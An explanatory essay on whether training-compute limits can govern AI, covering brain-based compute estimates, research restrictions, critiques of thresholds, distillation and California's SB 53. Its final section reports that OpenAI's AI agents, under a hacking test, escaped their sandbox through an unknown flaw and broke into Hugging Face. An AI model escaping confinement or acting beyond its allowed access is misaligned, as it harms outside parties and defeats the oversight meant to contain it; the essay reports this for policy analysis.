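Pilz and colleagues are fairly hopeful about what the top AI developers could do with their lead. The biggest spenders usually encounter new dangers first, so they can warn governments and use their better models to build defences. In computer security, a top developer's model could find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. The developer can also run far more copies of its model than most attackers can.

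This works only if the leader notices the danger. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that, without rigorous testing, developers may discover some capabilities only after release, when malicious users have access too. Defences also take time to install. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI can attack critical computer systems that nobody has yet secured. Four months is a short time to update the software of every hospital and power company.

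Biology is a harder case, because attack may be easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-predicting model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also think biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. A better model would then offer little protection, though governments could use the head start to restrict what an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, as Pilz and colleagues suggest.

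Large developers may not even be the first to develop dangerous capabilities in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. A single H100 running at the rate achieved in Llama's training could do that in three days.

A head start is also of limited use if nobody can control the model, because its developer couldn't rely on the model for defence. Responsible leading developers might refuse to build such a model, but the access effect would keep making it cheaper for everyone else to build. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a joint pause by the leading developers would probably work only while few others could build the model. For dangers that defences can't handle, they say governments may need "moratoria on specific research areas", a position close to Barnett's.

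### Restricting research into efficiency

Most of Barnett's recommendations for now are modest. Governments would track AI chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, keep chip production concentrated and fund better monitoring technology. They would also require developers to report what their models can do, and start talking to rival governments. The aim is to build what Barnett and Scher call an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand.

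None of these measures slows algorithmic progress, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett therefore expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI, along with work on distributed training and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it because ordinary home computers would otherwise eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they doubt that monitoring those computers would be practical and consider it morally undesirable.

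Limiting researchers' access to chips would be less intrusive, but it probably wouldn't do enough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and added up the compute used in the experiments reported in each innovation's original paper. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing them could still require many chips.

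These figures leave out failed experiments, innovations that companies kept secret, and much of the later work needed to show that an idea works in large models. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. Compute needs are rising, though, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might begin to slow progress.

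Governments would therefore have to verify what researchers are doing, which is much harder than finding a data centre. Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible mechanisms, and Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work the most promising for finding secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

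Inspectors could also check the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Someone who secretly discovered a better algorithm would then find it hard to use on the world's largest clusters. They could still use it on hidden ones, and the better the algorithm, the fewer hidden chips they would need.

Scher thinks a ban would discourage most people even if inspectors couldn't catch everyone. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter, and most people and companies obey the law. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, an efficiency gain that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. That would greatly extend the safety margin, but Scher calls the guess speculative, and progress might not slow as much as effort falls.

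These mechanisms could do serious harm. Some involve monitoring software on researchers' computers, or secure offices where they can't bring their own devices. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials would have trouble deciding which research to restrict, because it is hard to predict what research will lead to. Barnett concedes that slowing algorithmic progress would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks.

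Automated research could undo much of the advantage of having few people to watch. Once AI systems can do the work themselves, a secret project still needs chips and a capable model, but it no longer needs to recruit experts who might reveal it. According to Scher, closely monitoring AI systems at least raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But inspectors can only monitor the systems they know about, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge.

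## The case that a learner like the human brain would need little compute

Barnett worries that the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The human brain gives some idea of how far it could fall. A person can learn enough in about 30 years to run a company or do original research in biology, using a brain that draws roughly 20 watts. If a computer could learn the way a brain does, its entire training might take less compute than training runs companies have already completed, perhaps little enough to hide.

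Nobody knows how to write such a program. The argument is about what is physically possible, and it matters for compute governance because a limit on training compute does not protect against a method that needs less compute than the limit allows.

### From a brain's speed to a lifetime's total

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts on how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's cognitive work. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives most weight to a method that counts signals. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. An average synapse carries between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, so the whole brain carries 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce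 the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to reproduce them all.

Carlsmith puts the chance that a well-programmed computer could match the brain's abilities at 10^15 FLOP per second above 50%, and the chance that it would need more than 10^21 below 10%. Two or three H100s deliver 10^15 FLOP per second at the rate each chip achieved in Llama's training.

Getting from speed to training compute takes one more step. A brain learns while it runs, so it has no separate training phase, and its training compute is simply its speed multiplied by the time it has been learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds:

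10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The choice of age hardly matters, since stopping at 18 gives 6 × 10^23. The estimate of the brain's speed matters far more, because a tenfold change in it changes the total tenfold. The last column below assumes, as before, that chips run at the rate achieved in Llama's training.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | H100s needed for nine months |
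|---|---|---|
| 10^13, low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | 1 |
| 10^15, central estimate | 10^24 | 110 |
| 10^17, high end of the range | 10^26 | 11,000 |
| 10^21, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely to fall short | 10^30 | 110 million |

Carlsmith's range therefore runs from a single chip to a cluster that Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find. The central estimate is close to 100 chips, and they think a data centre with fewer chips than that may be quite difficult to find. On that estimate, someone who could hide 1,000 H100s for nine months would have about nine times the compute they needed, a safety margin of roughly 0.1. At the high end of the range, the margin would be 11. The compute in the table's last row would require more than five times as many chips as companies had sold by the end of 2025.

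If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, then 10^24 FLOP is enough for some learner, and a better design might need less. The figure of 10^24 would then be an upper bound on the minimum compute needed, but it is only as reliable as the estimate of 10^15. Carlsmith warns that little of the evidence is conclusive, and that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low numbers.

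### One lifetime or all of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used the estimate to forecast when companies could afford "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) makes several comparisons with biology, called anchors, each of which gives a different figure for the training compute required. The lifetime anchor is the multiplication above and gives about 10^24 FLOP.

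The evolution anchor gives about 10^41 FLOP. It counts the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived between the first neurons and modern humans, on the theory that this is what it took to produce a human brain. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years (2 × 10^16 seconds) ago. Cotra assumes that the world's animals have together performed about 10^25 FLOP per second ever since. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, could by themselves account for that figure, with about 10^21 alive at a time and each performing about 10^4 FLOP per second.

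The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart. About seven come from the longer time and the other ten from counting all the animals on the planet instead of one person. The lifetime anchor is the compute needed to run a good learning algorithm once, while the evolution anchor is the compute needed to find that algorithm by blind trial and error, including the failed trials. A developer who already had the algorithm would need only the lifetime anchor's compute.

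Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight and the evolution anchor only 10%. Most of the rest went to estimates of the compute needed to train a brain-sized neural network with 2020 methods, which came out well above 10^24 FLOP. In her post releasing the work, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the numbers as "very much in flux".

Experience since then supports her doubts about the lifetime anchor, at least as a forecast for current methods. Trinity Large, which anyone can download, took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, slightly more than a human lifetime on Carlsmith's central estimate, and Grok 4 took about 500 lifetimes. If 10^24 FLOP were enough with today's methods, there would already be many free models that could do whatever a capable adult can. The low figure therefore applies only to a learner that works differently from current models.

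### Could a gaming computer do it?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that such a learner is possible and that Carlsmith's central estimate is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The computer would have one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

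Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count of signals, but uses 10^13 to 10^14 a second and allows 1 FLOP for each. He argues that even this is generous, because it estimates the compute needed to imitate neurons, when only their result is needed. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers takes a laptop vastly more work than multiplying them directly. In a real example, one programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation of the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz machine, run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, while rougher imitations had run well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Byrnes would therefore cut the brain estimate by a further factor of perhaps 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for that particular number.

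By 2025 Byrnes was making a similar claim about training AI, not just running it. He guessed that a brain-like AI could reach human level from scratch with a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that would be 2 × 10^22. One gaming card could do it given enough time. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which would take about two months if each ran as fast as the chips that trained Llama.

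Byrnes bases much of his confidence on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of around 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of neurons, and he regards it as more or less one general algorithm that learns from scratch. The same design lets people see, speak, do physics and found companies. Theories of how it works conflict, and the simulations based on them do nothing of practical use. Byrnes takes this as a sign that an important algorithm is still undiscovered. He thinks language models lack it and compensate with enormous amounts of data and engineering.

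If he is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such a system once the method was public, and knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only a little. He also expects the change to come suddenly.

Byrnes's numbers are much less well supported than the general point. They depend on his own view of which computations matter in the brain, and the console example shows that imitation wastes compute but not how much it would waste for neurons. Still, compute governance would be difficult even if the true requirement were well above his estimate. Carlsmith's central figure is 50 times higher and would still need only 110 chips.

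### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Barnett works, thinks people should stop basing forecasts on these numbers. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary argument with several generations of forecasters. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

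Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can learn almost nothing by comparing them. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no better reason to predict its arrival from the amount of computation a brain performs.

The objection looks stronger with numbers. A 20-watt brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours over 30 years, while the servers in a 10^26 FLOP training run use about 89,000, or 17,000 times as much. Measured in FLOP, AI developers have also already passed a human lifetime, but only by a factor of about 100. Nothing in the biology shows which measure to trust.

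Byrnes argues that the more people know about building human-level AI, the less compute they will need. Nobody knows how much less, and the brain is only one data point, produced by evolution without any such knowledge. The figure of 10^24 FLOP is therefore weak evidence about how much compute the first successful brain-like learner would need. An early version might be inefficient enough to need a run of 10^27 FLOP, which governments would see. Byrnes still worries, because researchers do far more of their experimenting on small clusters than on giant ones. A university group that found a much better method might well get it to human level on whatever chips it had.

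None of this should reassure a government that relies on a compute limit. Yudkowsky is certain that a mind could match a human one with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel many things that a fast chip could do one after another with fewer operations. He also points out that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. He rejects the anchors as a way to predict when human-level AI will arrive, but if he is right about efficiency, the minimum compute needed is below the lifetime figure.

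### A large gap in data and a small one in compute

A person hears roughly 10^8 words by adolescence, while Llama 3.1-405B learned from 1.56 × 10^13 tokens, about five orders of magnitude more data. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses only about two orders of magnitude more compute than a human brain does over a lifetime, if that lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP.

The gaps differ because a brain does far more computation for every word it hears. Dividing 10^24 FLOP by 10^8 words gives 10^16 FLOP per word. Llama's training took about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, several thousand times less. Most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with words and goes to tasks such as seeing, moving and keeping track of other people. But a developer would need the full amount if all that activity turned out to be necessary.

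There is strong evidence that people learn from less data than language models do, but the evidence that they also use less compute is shaky. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP per second, the high end of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP and the compute gap disappears. If it runs at 10^13, the gap is four orders of magnitude. The comparison also slightly understates the models' efficiency, because they learn dozens of languages and more facts than any one person could.

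A brain-like learner would also need far less compute for training relative to running, and this difference matters more for governance. Barnett's case for watching training depends on training a system being much harder than running it. Llama's training compute would be enough to produce 47 trillion tokens, which would take about 450,000 years at the pace of ordinary speech. A brain's training compute is enough for 30 years of thinking, because the brain trains by thinking for those 30 years. The ratio of training compute to running compute is therefore about four orders of magnitude lower for a brain than for Llama. Byrnes, extrapolating from language models to a human-level system, puts the difference at about seven orders of magnitude and has no great explanation for it. With a brain-like learner, anyone with a few dozen times the hardware needed to run the system could train one within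 a year, so governments could no longer concentrate on the few places capable of training.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would trigger none of the legal thresholds, since even the European Union's is ten times higher. It would cost about $700,000 in rented chips at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would set it exactly at the central estimate for a brain-like learner. Such a learner would probably still fall below it, because Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough.

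A limit of 10^22 FLOP would cover nearly all of his range, but it would also apply to anyone who ran one H100 for nine months, and it would be close to unenforceable. Under Shavit's scheme, with 10 million chips in the world, catching a 10^24 FLOP run takes about 760,000 chip inspections a year, while catching a 10^22 FLOP run takes 76 million, or more than seven per chip.

These thresholds still work for the methods developers use now, but they don't protect against a learner as efficient as a brain, and raising or lowering them wouldn't fix that.

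### Did evolution do the training?

The most common reply to the lifetime calculation is that it leaves out evolution, which shaped the newborn's brain through hundreds of millions of years of selection. *Forecasting*, a chapter in an online AI safety textbook, describes evolution as a form of "pre-training" for the brain. On this view, childhood is more like fine-tuning, the final stage of making a language model, which is short and takes little compute. The full total would then be somewhere between 10^24 and 10^41.

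The usual answer is that the genome is too small to hold much training. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Llama's parameters fill 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body. Even if all of it described the brain, it would have one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so it can't set their strengths individually the way training sets a model's parameters. It can pass on a layout, some rules for learning, and drives such as hunger and curiosity.

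Byrnes adds that humans separated from chimpanzees recently by evolutionary standards, and that nothing on the African savannah selected people for building rockets, so people must learn such skills during their lives. He accepts that the genome contains some fine-tuning, but thinks a small team could reproduce it by trial and error.

That last step is the weakest part of the answer. A small file can take a lot of computation to find. An encryption key can be only 32 bytes long, and all the computers in the world could not find it by guessing. The size of the genome shows that evolution produced a short recipe, but not how many attempts it takes to get the recipe right. Some animals also inherit ready-made skills. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so a genome evidently has room for more than a blank learning algorithm.

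Researchers have advantages over evolution because they can reason about why an experiment failed, copy a good idea from one project to another, and look at a working brain. Yudkowsky therefore considers estimates based on evolution's total compute to be predictable overestimates. In his view, they appeal to people because they describe a method that requires no understanding.

For compute governance, it matters who uses the compute needed to find the recipe for such a learner, and when. If the search takes a great deal of compute, thousands of researchers could spread it over decades of experiments too small to notice. About half of the innovations Barnett examined would have needed no more than a single server. Once somebody publishes the recipe, everyone else needs only enough compute for one lifetime of learning. Evolution's head start is a reason to expect a longer wait for the recipe,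 but it doesn't make the eventual training run bigger.

However, developers who can't work out what evolution built into the brain's way of learning may be able to compensate by training a less well-designed learner for much longer. The training of today's language models may already be something like this. A partly brain-like system could then need far more than 10^24 FLOP, and its training would remain visible until somebody worked out the rest of the design.

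### Eyes and ears

Comparing words with tokens leaves out nearly everything a child takes in. Each eye sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second. Over the waking hours of 13 years, two eyes deliver about 700 terabytes, while Llama's training text comes to about 60. By this measure the child has had more than ten times as much data as the model, whereas counting words and tokens puts the child five orders of magnitude behind.

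Counting raw bits, however, overstates how much data people learn from. Most of what the eye sends is nearly identical to what it sent a moment before, whereas a large collection of text has a lot of new information on every page. People who are blind from birth also learn to speak, reason and do science as well as anyone else, so the efficiency of human learning can't depend on those 700 terabytes. Blind children still have hearing and touch, and like all children they can act on the world and find out what happens, or ask a question when they are confused. A language model in pretraining can't choose what to learn next.

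The true gap in data is therefore uncertain, and probably smaller than five orders of magnitude. But this objection doesn't change the 10^24 figure, because the estimate of the brain's speed covers everything the brain does, including processing sights and sounds. A developer would still have to supply the data, and if a brain-like learner needed years of rich interaction with a physical world, collecting that data might be harder than hiding the chips.

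### Whether brain activity translates into FLOP

Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP a computer would need to perform the same tasks as a brain, without claiming that neurons themselves add and multiply decimal numbers. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, and cautions that the estimate alone doesn't show which real machines would be adequate.

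Memory could be a serious obstacle. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so holding the network would take 1,250 of them, compared with the 110 estimated from the FLOP count. One neuroscientist's brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes for its connections, which was more than he had, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every step. Byrnes replies that a brain's learned knowledge, without the redundancy, comes to no more than about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on his gaming card. The two figures differ by a factor of 8,000, and nobody can tell which is closer without knowing how the brain stores what it learns.

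A brain-like program might also run inefficiently on AI chips, which work best on large, regular blocks of multiplication. Activity in the brain is sparse and irregular, with most synapses inactive at any moment. Even Llama's training, which suits the chips well, ran far below their rated speed. If a brain-like program used H100s a tenth as effectively as Llama's training did, the central estimate would rise from 110 chips running for nine months to about 1,100.

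Either difficulty would make the hardware easier to spot, though a cluster of 1,000 or so chips still falls in the range where Scher and colleagues are unsure. Neither would bring the run over a legal threshold, because thresholds are set by the amount of arithmetic, and chips that sit idle or serve mainly as storage add little to that total. The run would be more likely to show up in chip registries and cloud records.

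### Possible, but how soon?

The brain may prove that a learner can run on little compute without showing us how to build one, just as birds proved that heavy machines could fly thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Neuroscientists have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They found interesting patterns but could not explain how the chip processes information. If these methods can't explain a simple chip, more data about the brain may not be enough to explain the cortex.

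Events since 2020 also support the sceptics. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and found that progress had come mostly from bigger data centres and steady improvements to existing methods, much as Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of AI to make such calculations obsolete, and so far none has. Cotra's forecast of around 2050 now looks too late, but mainly because ordinary algorithmic progress was faster than she had guessed.

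A start-up or a well-funded university laboratory can now afford a run the size of a human lifetime, so many more people can test ideas at full scale than could ten years ago. But the largest companies have been able to afford such runs since about 2022, and they have had a strong reason to look for a method that would save them billions of dollars.

Byrnes answered in 2025 that a simple solution can still take a long time to find. He compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remained unproven despite a million-dollar prize. AI systems might shorten the search for better learning algorithms, but Byrnes doubted that language models would ever be more than useful tools in it.

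He guessed that a brain-like system would arrive in 5 to 25 years, so in 2030 at the earliest. That none exists in 2026 is hardly evidence against him, but it does count against anyone who expected researchers to work out how the brain learns as soon as the hardware was cheap enough.

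## The case that training compute is a poor measure of danger

A brain-like learner could make a compute limit ineffective, but nobody has invented one yet. Other critics think training compute is already a poor guide to which models are dangerous, even with today's methods. Their best evidence came in December 2026 from Anthropic, which had itself supported a compute threshold.

### The shifting link between compute and risk

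In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the correlations Heim and Koessler trace from compute to risk are too loose, and change too quickly, for a law to set a fixed compute threshold. To choose a threshold, a regulator needs to know roughly how much compute gives a model a particular dangerous skill, but researchers have a poor record of predicting when specific skills will appear.

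Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best scores from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credits cleaner training data, better fine-tuning, and training on text written by stronger models. A new model design could change the relationship between compute and performance again, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did after 2017.

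This evidence is weaker than it looks, because parameters are only one factor in training compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. The smaller model used 1.7 times as much compute, so a defender of thresholds would not be surprised that it performed better. But the general point still holds, since Barnett and others find that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three or more each year.

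Hooker also complains that lawmakers have never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rather than some other number. When she wrote, no model in use had reached 10^26, but much smaller models already produced toxic text and leaked private data. Training compute also doesn't reflect what developers do to make a model safe. Two models can use the same number of FLOP even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

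The revoked American order's threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, shows how a compute threshold can cover models that add little risk and miss riskier ones. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, since the model would then face only the much higher general threshold.

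### Ball's dilemma

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, thinks no compute threshold would work for long. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), he contrasts such thresholds with American law that regulates banks more strictly once they hold a certain amount of capital. The bank rule works tolerably well because companies generally want to grow. But compute is a cost, so developers already look for ways to get the same results with less of it, and a legal threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

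Ball dislikes both of the options governments then have. If they leave the threshold alone, the rules will cover more and more companies as compute gets cheaper, most of them harmless. If they raise the threshold to keep pace with the largest developers, smaller ones will soon reach the same capabilities while staying below it. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball cites GPT-4, which launched in March 2023 with 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks.

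If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. Compute per dollar doubles only every two to two and a half years, according to Sastry and colleagues, so the price of a 10^26 FLOP run would take about seven or eight years to fall tenfold. At these rates, a fixed threshold starts to miss strong models long before it catches many small companies.

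California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and tried to protect small companies by combining the 10^26 threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill's reach would therefore have narrowed as compute got cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26.

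### What one run's total leaves out

Even an accurate count of training compute would miss some of what makes a model capable, and the most familiar example is longer reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball thinks neither of its early versions would have met SB 1047's threshold, though the bill was meant to cover the next generation of frontier models. Hooker cites a 2023 estimate that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A tenfold gain would make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^26.

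A regulator can't add this to the developer's total in advance, because much of it depends on the user. Someone with a downloaded model can let it reason for longer, connect it to a search engine, or give it whole books to read with each question. Hooker gives the example of a user who supplies sensitive biological data that the model never saw in training.

Developers also train existing models further. The most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are raw ones that suit further training. Each new developer may add only a little compute to the large amount somebody else has already used. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, but a regulator still has to trace the model's history through several companies, some of them abroad. Ball mentions that the Japanese start-up Sakana AI merged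 existing models into a better one with very little computation.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save far more compute. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1-405B write a trillion tokens of text and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training on it takes 4.2 × 10^23, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24. Llama's own training took 31 times as much. The EU AI Act's explanatory text counts the compute used to generate training data, but the total would still be an eighth of the Act's threshold.

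The calculation doesn't show how good the smaller model would be. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, considers a similar case, in which the second model is nearly as capable as the first. It also describes a safeguard in the EU AI Act, which lets regulators classify a model by its benchmark results and other indicators as well as by its compute.

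The US and Chinese governments already disagree about distillation. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

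If the US official is right, Chinese developers' models are much more capable than their training compute suggests. But distillation requires a stronger model that someone has already trained, so it mainly helps developers who are catching up. A government that watches the largest training runs would normally know about the stronger model before the distilled copies appeared.

Finally, a threshold applies to one model at a time, but companies often run several together. Hooker points out that individually unremarkable models can form a much more capable system once they share tools and check each other's work. Nobody has specified whether a regulator should add up their training compute.

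### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so for years outsiders argued about thresholds using estimates. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models need. He said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives a detailed account of the statement.

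McCandlish concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people had expected, because better algorithms produced much of the recent improvement. He expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but he wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single run.

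The statement covers post-training, the stage that has grown fastest, as well as pretraining. It does not name the models or give a figure for each one. It applies only to models that Anthropic released in 2026, not to its unreleased models or those of its competitors.

In a comment on backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less, and Opus 5.0 possibly did. If he is right, a 10^26 threshold still covers the models that most need attention but misses the ones just behind them. Nesov also suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 partly by distillation from a Mythos model. If so, counting a share of the Mythos model's training would make the compute total for Opus 4.8 much larger.

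Ball had expected a threshold to miss strong models after governments raised it. California's stayed at 10^26, and frontier models slipped under it anyway.

The disclosure also affects the safety margin, which was about 11 for an actor who could hide 1,000 H100s for nine months and needed 10^26 FLOP. If some frontier models took 3 × 10^25 FLOP (an illustrative figure consistent with "considerably less"), the margin for copying one of them would be just over 3, but only if the actor had Anthropic's algorithms, which the company keeps secret. A frontier model also isn't necessarily dangerous. Nesov makes a similar reply to backslashN, who called the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov thinks whether it is bad depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that a model as strong as Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26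 FLOP with Anthropic's newest methods.

### Should the line move to 10^25?

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25. McCandlish says this could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and that the change would bring more of its models under the rules.

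David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, criticised a threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal AI safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he objected to burdening smaller developers with rules meant for the most advanced systems. The article notes that the leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Large companies can more easily afford to comply, so the rules might protect them from competition. Sacks's objection matches one side of Ball's dilemma, in which the law catches too many harmless firms.

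McCandlish's statement four days later weakens the comparison with 10^27. Most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the compute of the proposed line, and may not have exceeded it at all. Few small developers now train models above it. Trinity Large, from the start-up Arcee AI, for example, took about an eighth of 10^25 FLOP. But renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run cost only about $7 million in 2024, so more start-ups will be able to afford one each year.

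The effect of a compute threshold depends on whether it applies to every developer. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 10^25 threshold with a similar revenue test would spare most of the companies Sacks worries about, but it would also exempt a small company that had trained a dangerous model. California's legislators knew this, and the text of SB 53, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

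### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped through it, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently in search of information about the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

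California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the state said this incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). IT之家's account of McCandlish's statement attributes this to reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold, while KQED attributes it to the law's definition of an incident.

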